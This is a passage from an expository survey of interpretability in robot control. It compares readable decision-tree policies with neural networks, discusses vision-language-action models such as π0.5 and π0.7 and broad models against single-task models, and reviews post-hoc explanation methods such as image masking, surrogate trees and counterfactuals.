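| Lunar Lander | 8 | 233 | 149 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The trees did about as well as the networks on nearly all the tasks with up to eight variables. On Pendulum, scores varied too much between episodes for the difference to mean much. On the two running and walking robots, the trees scored about half as much as the networks. These trees had up to 1,024 leaves, so a tree small enough to read would probably score even lower. The tree beat the network on Lunar Lander, but that network scored below 200, the mark for success, so the result is little evidence of how trees compare with good networks.

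Kohler and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a model to predict how interpretable a task's best policies would be from the task's properties. The number of state variables accounted for 81% of the model's predictive importance when interpretability was measured by computing time, and 36% when it was measured by program size. For program size, the expert's reward and its margin over the pass mark each accounted for about 17%.

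This link is partly arithmetic. A linear policy needs one multiplication per variable for each action, so on Seaquest it needs 3,240 regardless of how well it plays. Tasks with many variables also tend to be harder in other ways, and 16 tasks are too few to separate the two effects. The number of variables is partly the designer's choice, so an engineer who can replace 50 raw readings with five meaningful quantities may be able to use a much smaller policy.

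### Checking small networks by computer

Kohler and colleagues also measured how long software takes to prove something about a policy. For Lunar Lander, an engineer might ask whether the policy pushes the craft downwards in any state close to the ground. The software either finds such a state or proves that none exists.

The researchers generated 500 random questions of this type for each task and timed the cases where the program proved that no such state existed, which is the answer a safety engineer wants. The time rose exponentially as the networks became less interpretable, by either measure.

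Larger networks are harder to check because each unit can be either active or inactive. A unit computes a weighted sum and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is not. A network with eight such units has up to 2⁸ = 256 combinations of active and inactive units, each with a different formula. With 32 units, there can be more than four billion combinations. A good checker can rule out many of them at once, but the work required in the worst case still grows very quickly with the number of units.

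The test covered only networks, because trees need different checking software and the times would not be comparable. It shows that small networks are easier to verify than larger ones, but not how either compares with a tree. Random questions are also easier to produce than useful ones, and Kohler and colleagues describe designing questions that cover every risk as an open problem.

### Rudin's case against a general trade-off

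Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models are *necessarily* less interpretable. Her claim is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of missed payments. She argues that complex and simple models usually perform about equally well on such data once an analyst has prepared it properly.

One of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 19th century. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But because people could read the simple models, they found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A benchmark on fixed data cannot show this kind of gain. The grid-world tree with no check for its goal is a similar case.

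In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model, which scores each quantity separately and adds up the scores. The model performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

Rudin also compares COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest, with a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but the two were about equally accurate on data from one Florida county. This is weaker evidence about the trade-off than it looks, since COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin herself says it would probably count as interpretable if the company published it.

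Most of these comparisons come from Rudin and her collaborators, but others have found similar results. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) quotes Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company now called FICO. His readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. On Herm and colleagues' small table of heart patients, a neural network's lead over a decision tree was not statistically significant.

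### Why many good models might include a simple one

Rudin's explanation starts from the *Rashomon set*, a name that comes from the statistician Leo Breiman. It contains every model that is almost as good as the best one:

Rashomon set = all models f in a class with loss(f) ≤ loss(f*) + ε

Here f* is the best model in the class, loss measures its errors, and ε is the extra error that the user will accept.

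Suppose two loan applicants have identical records, and one repays while the other defaults. No model can be right about both. If a dataset contains many such cases, even the best model is often wrong, and many quite different models perform almost as well. This noise also makes complex models generalise poorly, which leads analysts to favour simpler ones.

Having many good models guarantees a simple one only under a further assumption. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) formalizes the argument by assuming that simple models can approximate complex ones closely enough. If every complex model has a simple model within a distance δ, then a Rashomon set that contains some complex model and everything within δ of it must also contain a simple model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) extends this result to the number of simple models in the set,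 which grows with the number of such regions that fit into it without overlapping.

Crook and colleagues find the argument interesting but don't accept that it holds in every field. They say Rudin gives no independent reason to expect that the set is always large or always contains a simple model. They also point out that a tree stops being explainable if it has to grow very large to be accurate. Even with a proof that a good simple model exists, an engineer may be unable to find it, because finding the best decision tree is NP-hard.

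Rudin answers the last point well, at least for tabular data. In her 2025 essay, she says that current algorithms find small, accurate trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* reports an additive model for a competition dataset that took 3.15 seconds to fit. Rudin also objects to experiments that judge all decision trees by CART, a 1984 algorithm that never optimises the tree as a whole. This objection applies to Kohler and colleagues, who used a standard version of CART. Some of the gap they measured may therefore exist because CART didn't find the best trees.

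Searching for controllers is slower, however, because every change to a controller changes the states it encounters, so the data are never fixed. Crook and colleagues add development time to the trade-off as a third dimension. With more time, a team may find a policy that scores better on both performance and explainability, which moves the whole trade-off curve outwards. They add that a fair comparison would give the same time to a team that trains an opaque model and works on explaining it.

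Rudin also says in her essay that her argument depends on noisy outcomes and that the Rashomon effect may be weaker without them, which matters for robots. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not a matter of chance, so a model can in principle be right every time. She acknowledges that very complex networks dominate in vision and language for this reason.

A robot control task can have many good policies even without noise. On cart-pole, policies that disagree only while the pole is nearly upright can all earn full reward. When a task has many good policies, a designer can look for the simplest one. Researchers have proved that this works for mazes.

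### Mazes with an optimal decision tree

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, consider a robot on a grid with d dimensions and k obstacles. It moves one step at a time along one axis, each step costs 1, and it has to reach a known goal as cheaply as possible. They prove that some optimal policy is a decision tree of depth

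O(log k + 2ᵈ)

For a fixed number of dimensions, the number of questions per decision therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of obstacles. In two dimensions, the construction works like this:

1. Extend the edges of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze, and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles, and each rectangle is either completely free or completely blocked.
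2. Compute the shortest distance to the goal from every point where two lines cross.
3. Ask a series of questions about the robot's x and y coordinates to find the rectangle it is in, halving the possibilities each time.
4. For each of the rectangle's four corners, add the robot's distance to the corner and the corner's distance to the goal. Go to the corner with the smallest total.

The robot cannot move diagonally, so many routes between two points have the same length, and at least one of the shortest passes through a corner. The proof uses this fact to replace an arbitrary optimal policy with a simpler one.

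In a maze with 100 obstacles, there are 201 lines in each direction, so the tree takes about eight questions to find the robot's column, eight to find its row and three to choose a corner. A person could easily follow these 19 questions for a single decision. But the lines create about 40,000 rectangles, and the tree may need a separate branch for each, which would make the whole policy too large to read. Kohler and colleagues make the related objection that Mansour and colleagues treat the policy as interpretable because it is a tree, without measuring its interpretability.

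The theorem also needs strong assumptions. The obstacles must be boxes aligned with the axes, and the designer must know where they all are. If someone moves a box, the tree may be wrong and the designer has to build a new one. The robot must also know its exact position, and its moves must work as intended, except that Mansour and colleagues allow every move the same chance of leaving the robot where it is. This slows every route by the same factor, so the best route doesn't change. But if a robot could slip sideways down a staircase, a longer route away from the edge might be better.

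A warehouse robot with an accurate map comes fairly close to these conditions. Mansour and colleagues suggest that assembly robots could also fit, but with more dimensions. For an arm with six joints, however, 2ᵈ is 64, and a box on the workbench does not generally correspond to a box in the space of joint angles.

### Cameras and contact

In all these favourable cases, the model's inputs are quantities that people understand. Even Kohler and colleagues' Atari policies received lists of objects and their positions instead of screen images. A robot with a camera has to extract such quantities from pixels, and Crook and colleagues doubt that people can write simple rules for doing so. Nobody has managed to define a cup accurately in terms of pixel brightness, though almost everyone can recognise one. Researchers tried for decades to design visual features by hand, but networks that learned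 their own features eventually performed better. Crook and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that some patterns are too complex for simple models to capture.

The final choice of action can be simple even when the input is an image. In work by Qian and colleagues, a network reduced four successive 84-by-84-pixel screen images to 16 learned features, and a readable decision tree chose the action from these. On Ms. Pac-Man, the trees earned almost exactly the same reward as the two original networks that gave a meaningful comparison. On Road Runner, they earned 99% and 103% of the original networks' reward.

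The trees are still not readable in any useful sense. On one path for Ms. Pac-Man, the policy takes action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A person can follow these steps but cannot tell whether feature 13 represents a ghost, a wall or some mixture of the two. Qian and colleagues leave assigning meanings to the features for future work. The perception network is now the opaque part, and the small gap in reward does not show how much performance would be lost by making that network readable.

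Rudin's best reply is a network that recognises objects by comparing them with examples. To identify a bird, it finds parts of the image that resemble stored parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a particular species, and adds up the similarities. These comparisons are part of the calculation, not a post-hoc explanation. The networks were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were built from, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites such results as evidence that the Rashomon set exists in computer vision too. The results do show that a network can be made partly readable with little or no loss of accuracy. A person can see which parts of the image the network matched, but the similarity scores still come from layers that nobody can read. Recognising a bird is also an easier test than controlling a robot, where an error affects what the camera sees next.

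There is less evidence about contact forces. The walking robots in Kohler and colleagues' and Ringer and Tokic's tests push against the ground, but their policies receive only joint positions and speeds, not force readings. The trees lost about half the reward on Walker2d and HalfCheetah and none on Swimmer, which pushes against fluid. This suggests that contact matters, but Swimmer also has only two motors while the other two robots have six, so contact may not be the cause.

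A tree with a fixed action at each leaf can apply only a limited number of different forces. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree that balances a pole by switching between forces, which keeps the pole swaying within limits, whereas a network holds it still. A small sway may be harmless for a pole, but a gripper that switched forces in the same way would alternately squeeze and loosen its hold on an egg. Trees with linear formulas at their leaves, such as ICCTs, can vary the force smoothly within each leaf, although the force can still jump when the robot moves from one leaf to the next.

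## Why robots that do many tasks run on opaque models

Every readable controller so far had a short list of named inputs, such as speed or tilt, and a fixed task. A robot that handles many objects, rooms and instructions has neither. Its designers cannot list the inputs in advance, so they train a large network to extract its own features from camera images and text, and nobody can read those features.

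### One known part or any kitchen

Take an arm behind a fence that moves one kind of metal part from a holder to a tray. An engineer could write its whole policy in four lines:

```
if gate_open or force > 40 newtons:        stop
else if gripper_empty and part_present:    pick up the part
else if part_gripped and slot_free:        place it in the next slot
otherwise:                                 wait
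```

The policy has six inputs, and each comes from a simple sensor or a counter. Six are enough because people have arranged the surroundings to suit the robot. The fence keeps people out, and the holder keeps every part in the same position, so nobody has to write a rule for a part that is lying upside down.

A robot that tidies kitchens in strangers' homes faces the same decisions with much less settled beforehand:

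| Decision | Fenced arm | Any kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | Always the same part | Anything people keep in a home |
| Where is it? | In the holder | Anywhere, perhaps under something else |
| How should the gripper hold it? | One width, one force | Depends on shape, weight, contents and wetness |
| Where does it go? | The next free slot | Depends on the household |
| When is the job done? | When the tray is full | Depends on what the owner means by "tidy" |

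Some kitchen rules are still short and easy to read, such as "Put dirty dishes in the sink," which is right in most homes. But to apply the rule, a robot has to recognize a dirty dish, and nobody can define a dirty dish in terms of pixels any better than they can define a cup.

A network could supply "dirty dish" as a named input to a readable rule. This works as long as the designers can name everything that matters, but in physical work they soon reach details they cannot name. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes the look of a neatly folded T-shirt as hard to express in language and notes that "open the fridge door" leaves out how the arm should grasp the handle.

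A robot that handles 200 kinds of object, each in one of three conditions (clean, dirty or broken) and one of 20 places, also faces 12,000 combinations, not counting the different ways to grip each object. Collecting an example of each combination is no easier than writing a rule for each. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier model from the same company, calls it infeasible to cover the plausible situations in a task like cleaning a kitchen just by recording more robot data.

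Designers turn to one large network when both the places and the tasks vary. New places alone do not require one. Black and colleagues point out that robots limited to a few basic actions, such as picking things up, have worked in entirely new homes with methods that build in assumptions about the task. Those methods do not readily extend to the full range of household jobs.

### Inside a vision-language-action model

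A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts as a vision-language model, a network that companies train on images and text from the web to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Engineers then train it further on recordings of robots at work, mostly made by people steering the robots by remote control. For each moment in a recording, training makes the model more likely to output the movement that followed, given the images and the instruction.

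π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters and works in five stages:

1. A vision encoder turns the images into tokens, which are lists of numbers that the rest of the network can process. There are up to four cameras, and up to six recent frames from each.
2. The instruction becomes tokens too, and so do the positions of the robot's joints.
3. A shared network of 4 billion parameters, which includes the encoder, combines all the tokens.
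4. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", turns the result into a chunk of 50 movement steps.
5. A simple controller drives each joint towards its target position.

A chunk covers one second at 50 steps per second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before switching to a newer chunk based on newer images.

The current images from four cameras contain about 2.4 million colour values, whereas Lunar Lander has eight state variables. Even among simple tasks, policies tended to be less readable when the task had more variables. The controller in the last stage is easy to read, but it only follows the targets it receives. Black and colleagues say that π0.5 has the same kind of controller, with no separate trajectory planning or collision detection.

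The fourth stage can take two forms. In the first, the network divides movement into discrete tokens and predicts them one at a time, as a language model predicts words. Black and colleagues report that this form is fast to train but too slow for real-time control. In the second, a continuous generator produces the whole chunk of movement together. Black and colleagues trained π0.5 on tokens for 280,000 steps, then added a generator and trained on both for another 80,000.

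The generator learns by a method called flow matching. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, set out the calculation. Training takes a recorded movement, mixes it with random noise, and teaches the network the direction from the noise to the movement:

```
mixture(t) = (1 − t) × noise + t × movement     (t between 0 and 1)
direction  = movement − noise
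```

In use, the generator starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in a few small steps. Suppose the noise for one joint is −0.4 and the right target is 0.6. The direction is 1.0, so five equal steps give −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. π0.7 also takes five steps, but it predicts the direction again at each step, for every number in the chunk at once. A robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers per movement step, or 700 per chunk.

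The noise is useful because many tasks have several good solutions. If half the recordings show an arm passing a cup on the left and half on the right, a network trained to predict the average would steer into the cup. A generator can produce either route. But the same images and instruction can lead to different movements on different runs, so the best explanation for why the arm went left may be the random numbers the generator started with.

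For a command such as "put the dishes in the sink", π0.5 first produces a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate". The action expert then works from the subtask and the images, without the original command. A person can read the subtask, but not the computation that chose it or the one that turns it into movement. Wulff and Cangelosi describe the internal mechanisms of such models as largely a black box, and they are among the researchers who test whether the movements depend on the instruction at all.

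The training data also make behaviour harder to trace. In the first phase of π0.5's training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as other types of robot and captioned images from the web. When Black and colleagues left out the web data, the model got worse at following instructions about kinds of object that were missing from the robot data. When they left out the data from other robots, it got worse at the household tasks in general. A successful grasp in a new kitchen may therefore depend on data from both a laboratory arm and captioned photos, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

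### Models that also predict images

Unlike a VLA, which outputs movements without predicting their effects, a *world-action model* also models what will happen. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines it as a policy built on a pretrained video or world model, which represents or predicts how the scene will change and outputs matching actions. This approach is appealing because web video shows how objects fall, fold and slide, and there is far more of it than robot data.

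Designs differ in how they connect the pictures to the movements. 1X, which makes the humanoid robot NEO, first generates a video of the task, then derives the robot's actions from it. NVIDIA's models based on Cosmos 3 predict actions and future camera views jointly. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* says that the smaller of them, with 4 billion parameters, runs on a computer inside the robot at 15 control steps per second. *OpenWAM*, a research framework from Stanford, supports both designs so that researchers can compare them. NVIDIA, which makes world-action models, also says they need fewer demonstrations than VLAs to adapt to new robots.

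π0.7 sits between the two types. It is a VLA, but a second network can give it pictures of the near future, such as a gripper closed around a handle, as an extra input. Its makers call this second network lightweight, although they built it from an image model with 14 billion parameters. It draws a new picture for each subtask, or after four seconds. The pictures proved critical when Ai and colleagues asked for food to go from the microwave to the fridge, since all the recordings showed the opposite.

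Predicted images let people check what a robot is about to do. If an image shows a glass on its side, an operator could stop the robot before it knocks the glass over. In 1X's design, the predicted video also helps determine the robot's movement. When a network instead produces images and movements in parallel, the two may not agree. In both cases, the image is only a forecast and doesn't show why the network chose that future.

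### Broad models against single-task models

The most careful comparison is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, by the Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025). The team trained one policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including its own demonstrations of more than 500 tasks, and compared it with policies trained from scratch on one task each. The team ran 1,800 real-world trials, in which the judges did not know which policy was controlling the robot, and many more in simulation.

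The next table covers 16 simulated tasks that were part of the broad model's training. "Fine-tuned" means the team trained the model further on a single task before testing it on that task. "Changed conditions" means the test differed systematically from the training data.

| Broad model compared with single-task policy | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, usual conditions | 3 | 12 | 1 |
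| Fine-tuned, changed conditions | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Not fine-tuned, usual conditions | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Not fine-tuned, changed conditions | 4 | 10 | 2 |

Training on many tasks helped most when conditions changed, and mainly after fine-tuning. On real robots, the multi-task model without fine-tuning did worse than the single-task policy in three of eight comparisons and never clearly better. The team later found an error in how it had scaled the training data, which may have worsened that model's results.

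The saving in data was larger. When the broad model had to learn a new real-world task, setting a breakfast table, fine-tuning it on 15% of the demonstrations gave better results than training a single-task policy on all of them. In simulation, the fine-tuned model needed less than 30% of the data to perform as well as a single-task policy.

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 no longer needs fine-tuning to match specialist models. The same model did as well as separate specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and it folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour than they did. Part of this performance comes from the specialists, because π0.7's training data included recordings of their runs. Versions trained without any recordings of earlier models did worse. This is distillation in the opposite direction from the decision trees, because many narrow networks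 help train one broad network.

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports that single-task experts slightly outperformed multi-task policies on the tasks used in training. However, one training run over 16 tasks needed 2.9 times fewer steps than 16 separate runs to achieve a similar improvement.

Specialist models can't match general-purpose ones on tasks and in places outside their training. Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data, where it had to put dishes in the sink, clothes in the laundry basket and items in a drawer. They measured the share of steps it completed over ten trials per task and report consistent success. They also varied the number of homes in the training data from 3 to 104. As that number grew, performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally improved, and at 104 it was similar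 to that of a model trained on the test homes. Mobile robots supplied only about 400 hours of the recordings.

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7's success rates are often above 90% on tasks from its training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a different robot. In one test, the model folded a shirt with a pair of large industrial arms in 80% of attempts, although all its folding data came from other robots. Ten experienced human operators, also folding with those arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control.

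The highest success rates come from a company called Generalist. The Robot Report gives its averages across several tasks as 19% for policies trained from scratch, 64% for its fine-tuned GEN-0 model and 99% for GEN-1. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, describes the tasks as simple. At 99%, a robot that repeated one of them 1,000 times a day would still fail about ten times. According to Generalist's *GEN-1*, the model learned from half a million hours of real-world data, almost 300 times as much as Toyota's. Li reports that its successor, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. After researchers taught it to use a brush, it also used a banana to sweep blocks into a bowl.

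Precise work is harder. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained a model on 15,060 hours of recordings from 12 types of robot. Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) reports that the model plugged in an Ethernet cable 70% of the time, far below what a factory would accept.

Almost all these numbers come from the companies that built the models. They are also weak evidence of how much performance a readable policy would sacrifice, because the Toyota and Physical Intelligence experiments compare networks with other networks. Toyota's single-task policies are as opaque as its broad one. The case that a readable policy could not tidy a kitchen rests on the argument about inputs and on the fact that nobody has built one that can.

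### Broad models in use

In December 2026, Amazon's robotics laboratory presented FAR-1, a model with 62 billion parameters meant as a common base for robot applications. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026), the model takes in text, images and depth maps, and can output object outlines, distances and future images. Most of it consists of specialised sub-networks, only some of which are active for any one input. Amazon says it can produce a short response to a new camera image in under 200 milliseconds.

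FAR-1 replaces several separate tools that robot builders used to combine, such as those for recognising objects and estimating depth. In Amazon's own tests, it scored 58.1 at outlining objects from a free-text description, against 54.1 for SAM 3, a specialised model from Meta. Amazon also says FAR-1 beats the vision-language models that several robot systems are built on. The outlining score measures perception, not how often a robot built on FAR-1 would finish its job. Combining the tools also makes faults harder to find. With separate tools, an engineer can check whether the depth estimate or the object label was wrong. FAR-1 can still output both, but all its tasks share one internal representation.

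Businesses already use other broad models. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says Telexistence runs VLAs on its convenience-store robots. A laundry business quoted by Physical Intelligence uses Physical Intelligence's models to fold clothes in laundromats and homes. Its remote staff still step in to get some folds right, though the models have improved at this. General-purpose AI companies are also moving toward running robots with broad models. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that OpenAI moved its robotics researchers to other teams as its general models started running robots.

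Some large models in warehouses have a single job. Ambi Robotics trained PRIME-1 on 20 million images from its own sorting robots, and uses it for picking packages and checking quality. The packages vary so much that the possible inputs are hard to list. Amazon's DeepFleet has an even narrower task. It predicts the traffic of mobile robots inside a building, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*. This is hard even without cameras, because hundreds of robots can get in each other's way. A wide range of tasks is therefore a common reason to use an opaque model, but not the only one.

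### Failures that are hard to foresee

Researchers could predict where the grid-world tree would fail by reading it. Nobody can read a VLA this way, so people find its faults only when they happen to test a situation that triggers them.

Robots face too many situations to test them all. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists factors that vary in ordinary use, including camera angle, the wording of the instruction, the starting positions of robot and objects, and table height. Six such factors with five settings each make 15,625 combinations. Toyota's team used 50 attempts for each real-world test. At that rate, testing every combination for a single task would take more than 780,000 attempts. The 2026 paper proposes a statistical method that picks the most informative combinations to try next. *RoboArena* (2025) instead spreads the work across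 many sites, where evaluators compare pairs of policies on tasks they choose.

Small changes in how a task is worded can greatly affect how often a robot succeeds. Physical Intelligence's researchers once tried to get a robot to use an air fryer, and it succeeded 5% of the time. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup* quotes one of them, Shi, as saying that half an hour spent rewording the explanation raised this to 95%. A customer who used the old wording would have had a robot that almost never worked.

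Toyota's team fine-tuned the broad model to turn a cup upside down, and it then left the simulated robot motionless in 89 of 200 runs. The same model without fine-tuning did much better, and so did the single-task policy. The fault did not appear when the team changed the test conditions, which people would expect to make the task harder, so no rule of thumb about easy and hard cases would have predicted it.

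It is also unclear which tasks are new to a broad model. Ai and colleagues admit that their dataset is too large and varied for them to be certain. This matters to anyone planning to use the model, because its success rate might be above 90% or nearer 60% depending on whether the task is new.

Broad models don't necessarily fail more often than narrow ones. Toyota's fine-tuned model held up better when conditions changed than the single-task networks, which are just as opaque. A fairer criticism of broad models is that their range encourages people to use them in many more situations than anyone has tested.

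### Jobs where breadth is wasted

Many robots do only one task. Maham and Tashfa (2025), in *Deep Learning Perspective of Scene Understanding in Autonomous Robots*, write that most service and cleaning robots still do only predefined or repetitive work. Amazon has invested in FAR-1, but its fleet also includes many specialised carriers, which would gain nothing from unrelated skills such as folding clothes. The Robot Report describes Hercules, which lifts up to 1,250 pounds of inventory, Titan, which carries twice that, and Pegasus, which has a conveyor for single packages.

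Broad training can still help with a narrow job if the robot has to work from camera images. Such training cut the number of demonstrations needed for Toyota's breakfast table to less than a sixth, which saves people time. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that uses this approach. A customer uploads recordings of one application, the company fine-tunes its broad model on them, and the resulting model runs on the company's servers.

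The customer then has a specialized model built on a general one. It may need far less data than a network trained from scratch, but it can also have faults unrelated to the customer's own recordings, as the motionless robot suggests. Physical Intelligence says it can update the underlying models rapidly, so a customer who has thoroughly tested one version may have to repeat the tests on the next.

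Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the robot would otherwise need. A company that sorts mixed second-hand clothes would need a large network anyway, so it might as well start from a good one. The fenced arm has six inputs and a four-line policy, and it needs no demonstrations.

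## Explaining an opaque controller after it has been trained

A company whose robot needs a large network could keep the network and add a post-hoc explanation. The robot would lose no performance, because the network would still control it. But the explanation can be wrong, so the company needs a way to check it. The most direct check is to change the cause given in the explanation and see whether the robot behaves differently.

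The next table lists four methods that researchers have tried on robots.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Camera images with some parts hidden | A map of the parts that affect the movement | It gives the place in the image, not the property that matters there |
| Surrogate model | Recorded situations and actions | A small model that imitates the controller | It is wrong wherever the imitation is wrong |
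| Counterfactual | One situation and the robot's action | A similar situation with a different action | The situation may be physically impossible |
| Sparse autoencoder | The network's internal activity | Features that an engineer can switch off or amplify | The features may have no clear meaning |

### Hiding parts of the image

If an arm reaches for a cup because of the cup, hiding the cup should change the movement, and hiding the wall behind it should not. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, use this idea to give each patch of an image an Interventional Significance Score. They tested it on π0.5, Physical Intelligence's VLA:

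1. Record the movement that the model outputs for the unaltered images.
2. Blur a random selection of patches and record the new movement.
3. Add the squared difference between the two movements to the score of every blurred patch.
4. Repeat with 100 random selections and average the scores.

Blurring the cup adds a large number to its patches every time. The wall's patches get a large number only when the same selection includes the cup, so their average is lower.

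Zhang and colleagues then calculate how much the model relies on things that have nothing to do with the task, such as shadows and background textures:

nuisance ratio = high-scoring patches on irrelevant things / all high-scoring patches

If 6 of 20 high-scoring patches lie on the wall, the ratio is 0.3. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on simulated tasks and tested it on 41 tasks: 18 from its training, 13 similar to those, and 10 with new objects and actions. The ratio correlated with the success rate at −0.77, so it accounted for about 59% of the variation in success.

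This is weaker evidence that the score predicts generalisation than it seems. The correlation covers familiar and new tasks together, and a model probably succeeds more often and relies less on the background when it knows the task, which could explain some of the correlation. An engineer already knows which tasks were in the training data and wants to find out which new ones will fail. Zhang and colleagues also tried five cut-offs for "high-scoring" and highlight the one with the strongest correlation. They tested only one model.

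The score seems more faithful than the usual shortcut, a map of the network's attention weights, which determine how strongly it uses each patch. When the researchers altered irrelevant parts of the image, changes in the score map correlated with changes in the movement at 0.64 to 0.78, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for attention maps. But attention maps need only one run of the network, while the score takes about 5 seconds per explanation, roughly 65 times as long as choosing an action. The nuisance ratio also needs an outline of everything irrelevant in the image. A simulator can supply this, but on a real robot another network has to draw it, and its mistakes affect the ratio.

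Even a correct map may not show what the network has learned. In *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making*, Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024) trained a small wheeled robot to avoid an orange box, using 175 images with the box and 175 without. The network classified every validation image correctly. Twenty engineering students read a description of the training, and many guessed that the network had learned to recognise orange. A map that highlighted the box would have been consistent with this guess.

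Sagar and colleagues instead tested named concepts. They collected images of dark things and of light things, and found the direction in the network's internal activity that best separated the two sets. They then checked whether a small shift in that direction made the network favour "obstacle". The results suggested that the network had learned to avoid dark objects, and avoided the orange box because it counted as dark. The researchers confirmed this by changing the box's brightness step by step. When they retrained only the network's last layer, orange mattered more than darkness, as they had intended.

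The method also estimates its own uncertainty. Many directions may separate the two sets of images about equally well, and if they lead to different answers, the engineer should not rely on any one of them. The method's main weakness is that it tests only the concepts people propose, so someone has to think of darkness first.

Both methods measure the effect on the network's immediate output, but a changed movement may not affect the outcome of the task. An arm can take a different path to the cup and still pick it up. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) therefore measures the effect on the outcome. It divides a successful run into phases and replaces one input during one phase, for example by using an average image instead of the wrist camera's view. The robot then continues from the resulting state. When a VLA was tested this way on 30 simulated tasks, the most important input changed from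 one phase to the next in 25 of them. In one group of tasks, the instruction mattered most at the start, and the wrist camera and joint positions mattered more later.

Removing the inputs that Kim and Park's method ranked highest reduced success more than removing those with the largest effect on the next movement (0.81 against 0.67 on their measure). The ranking needs many runs because an input's importance depends on which others are available. The researchers add the inputs back one at a time, in 128 random orders. Five phases and four inputs make 20 combinations, so each order takes 21 runs and the whole calculation takes 2,688. At one minute per run, explaining one task on a real robot would take about 45 hours, not counting the time someone spends putting the objects back.

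### Fitting a simple model to the behaviour

A distilled tree can also serve as a surrogate model, which people read while the original controller keeps running the robot.

*A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2023) describes a surrogate model for robot boats. The researchers treated the boats' software as a black box, although it was not a neural network, so that their method would work for any controller. They recorded ten simulated missions and fitted a decision tree with at most 15 leaves to the data. The tree uses five pieces of information, such as the current objective and whether the boat has found an obstacle, to predict which of six behaviours the boat will choose. A text generator turns the result into a sentence for the operator.

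The tree was right about 90% of the time in simulation and 99% of the time in a trial with two real boats in Boston. The trial was easier because it left out holding position, one of the behaviours that the tree had confused in simulation. The remaining errors all confused travelling to an area with surveying it. In one simulated mission, the boat had already started its survey, but the explanation still described it as travelling. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that the boat's software used some internal state that the tree did not receive.

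An overall accuracy of 99% can be misleading, because the errors came when the boat switched from one behaviour to another, which is when an operator is especially likely to ask what it is doing.

If a small decision tree can imitate the controller in every situation, the designer could let the tree control the robot and would not need the network. Otherwise, some of the tree's explanations will be wrong. A surrogate like this is most useful when it is accurate enough to be informative but makes rare errors that would be too dangerous in a controller.

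This middle ground is much smaller for a robot that works from camera images. The boats' tree had five named inputs, but a tree for π0.5 would need names for everything in a kitchen that affects the robot's movement. Designers chose a network because they lacked such names.

### Asking what would have changed the action

A counterfactual explanation answers a question such as "Why did you turn left instead of right?" by describing a similar situation in which the robot would have turned right. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) uses a surrogate tree to search for such situations. One of its examples is a network that docks a ship in a simulated harbour, using eight numbers about the ship's position and speed to control three thrusters.

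The tree has 312 leaves, each with its own linear formulas. The search starts from the leaf that covers the current state and moves outwards through the tree. In each leaf, it looks for a state that leads to a clearly different action but differs from the current state in as few quantities and by as little as possible. The method then gives this state to the network and reports the action the *network* chooses.

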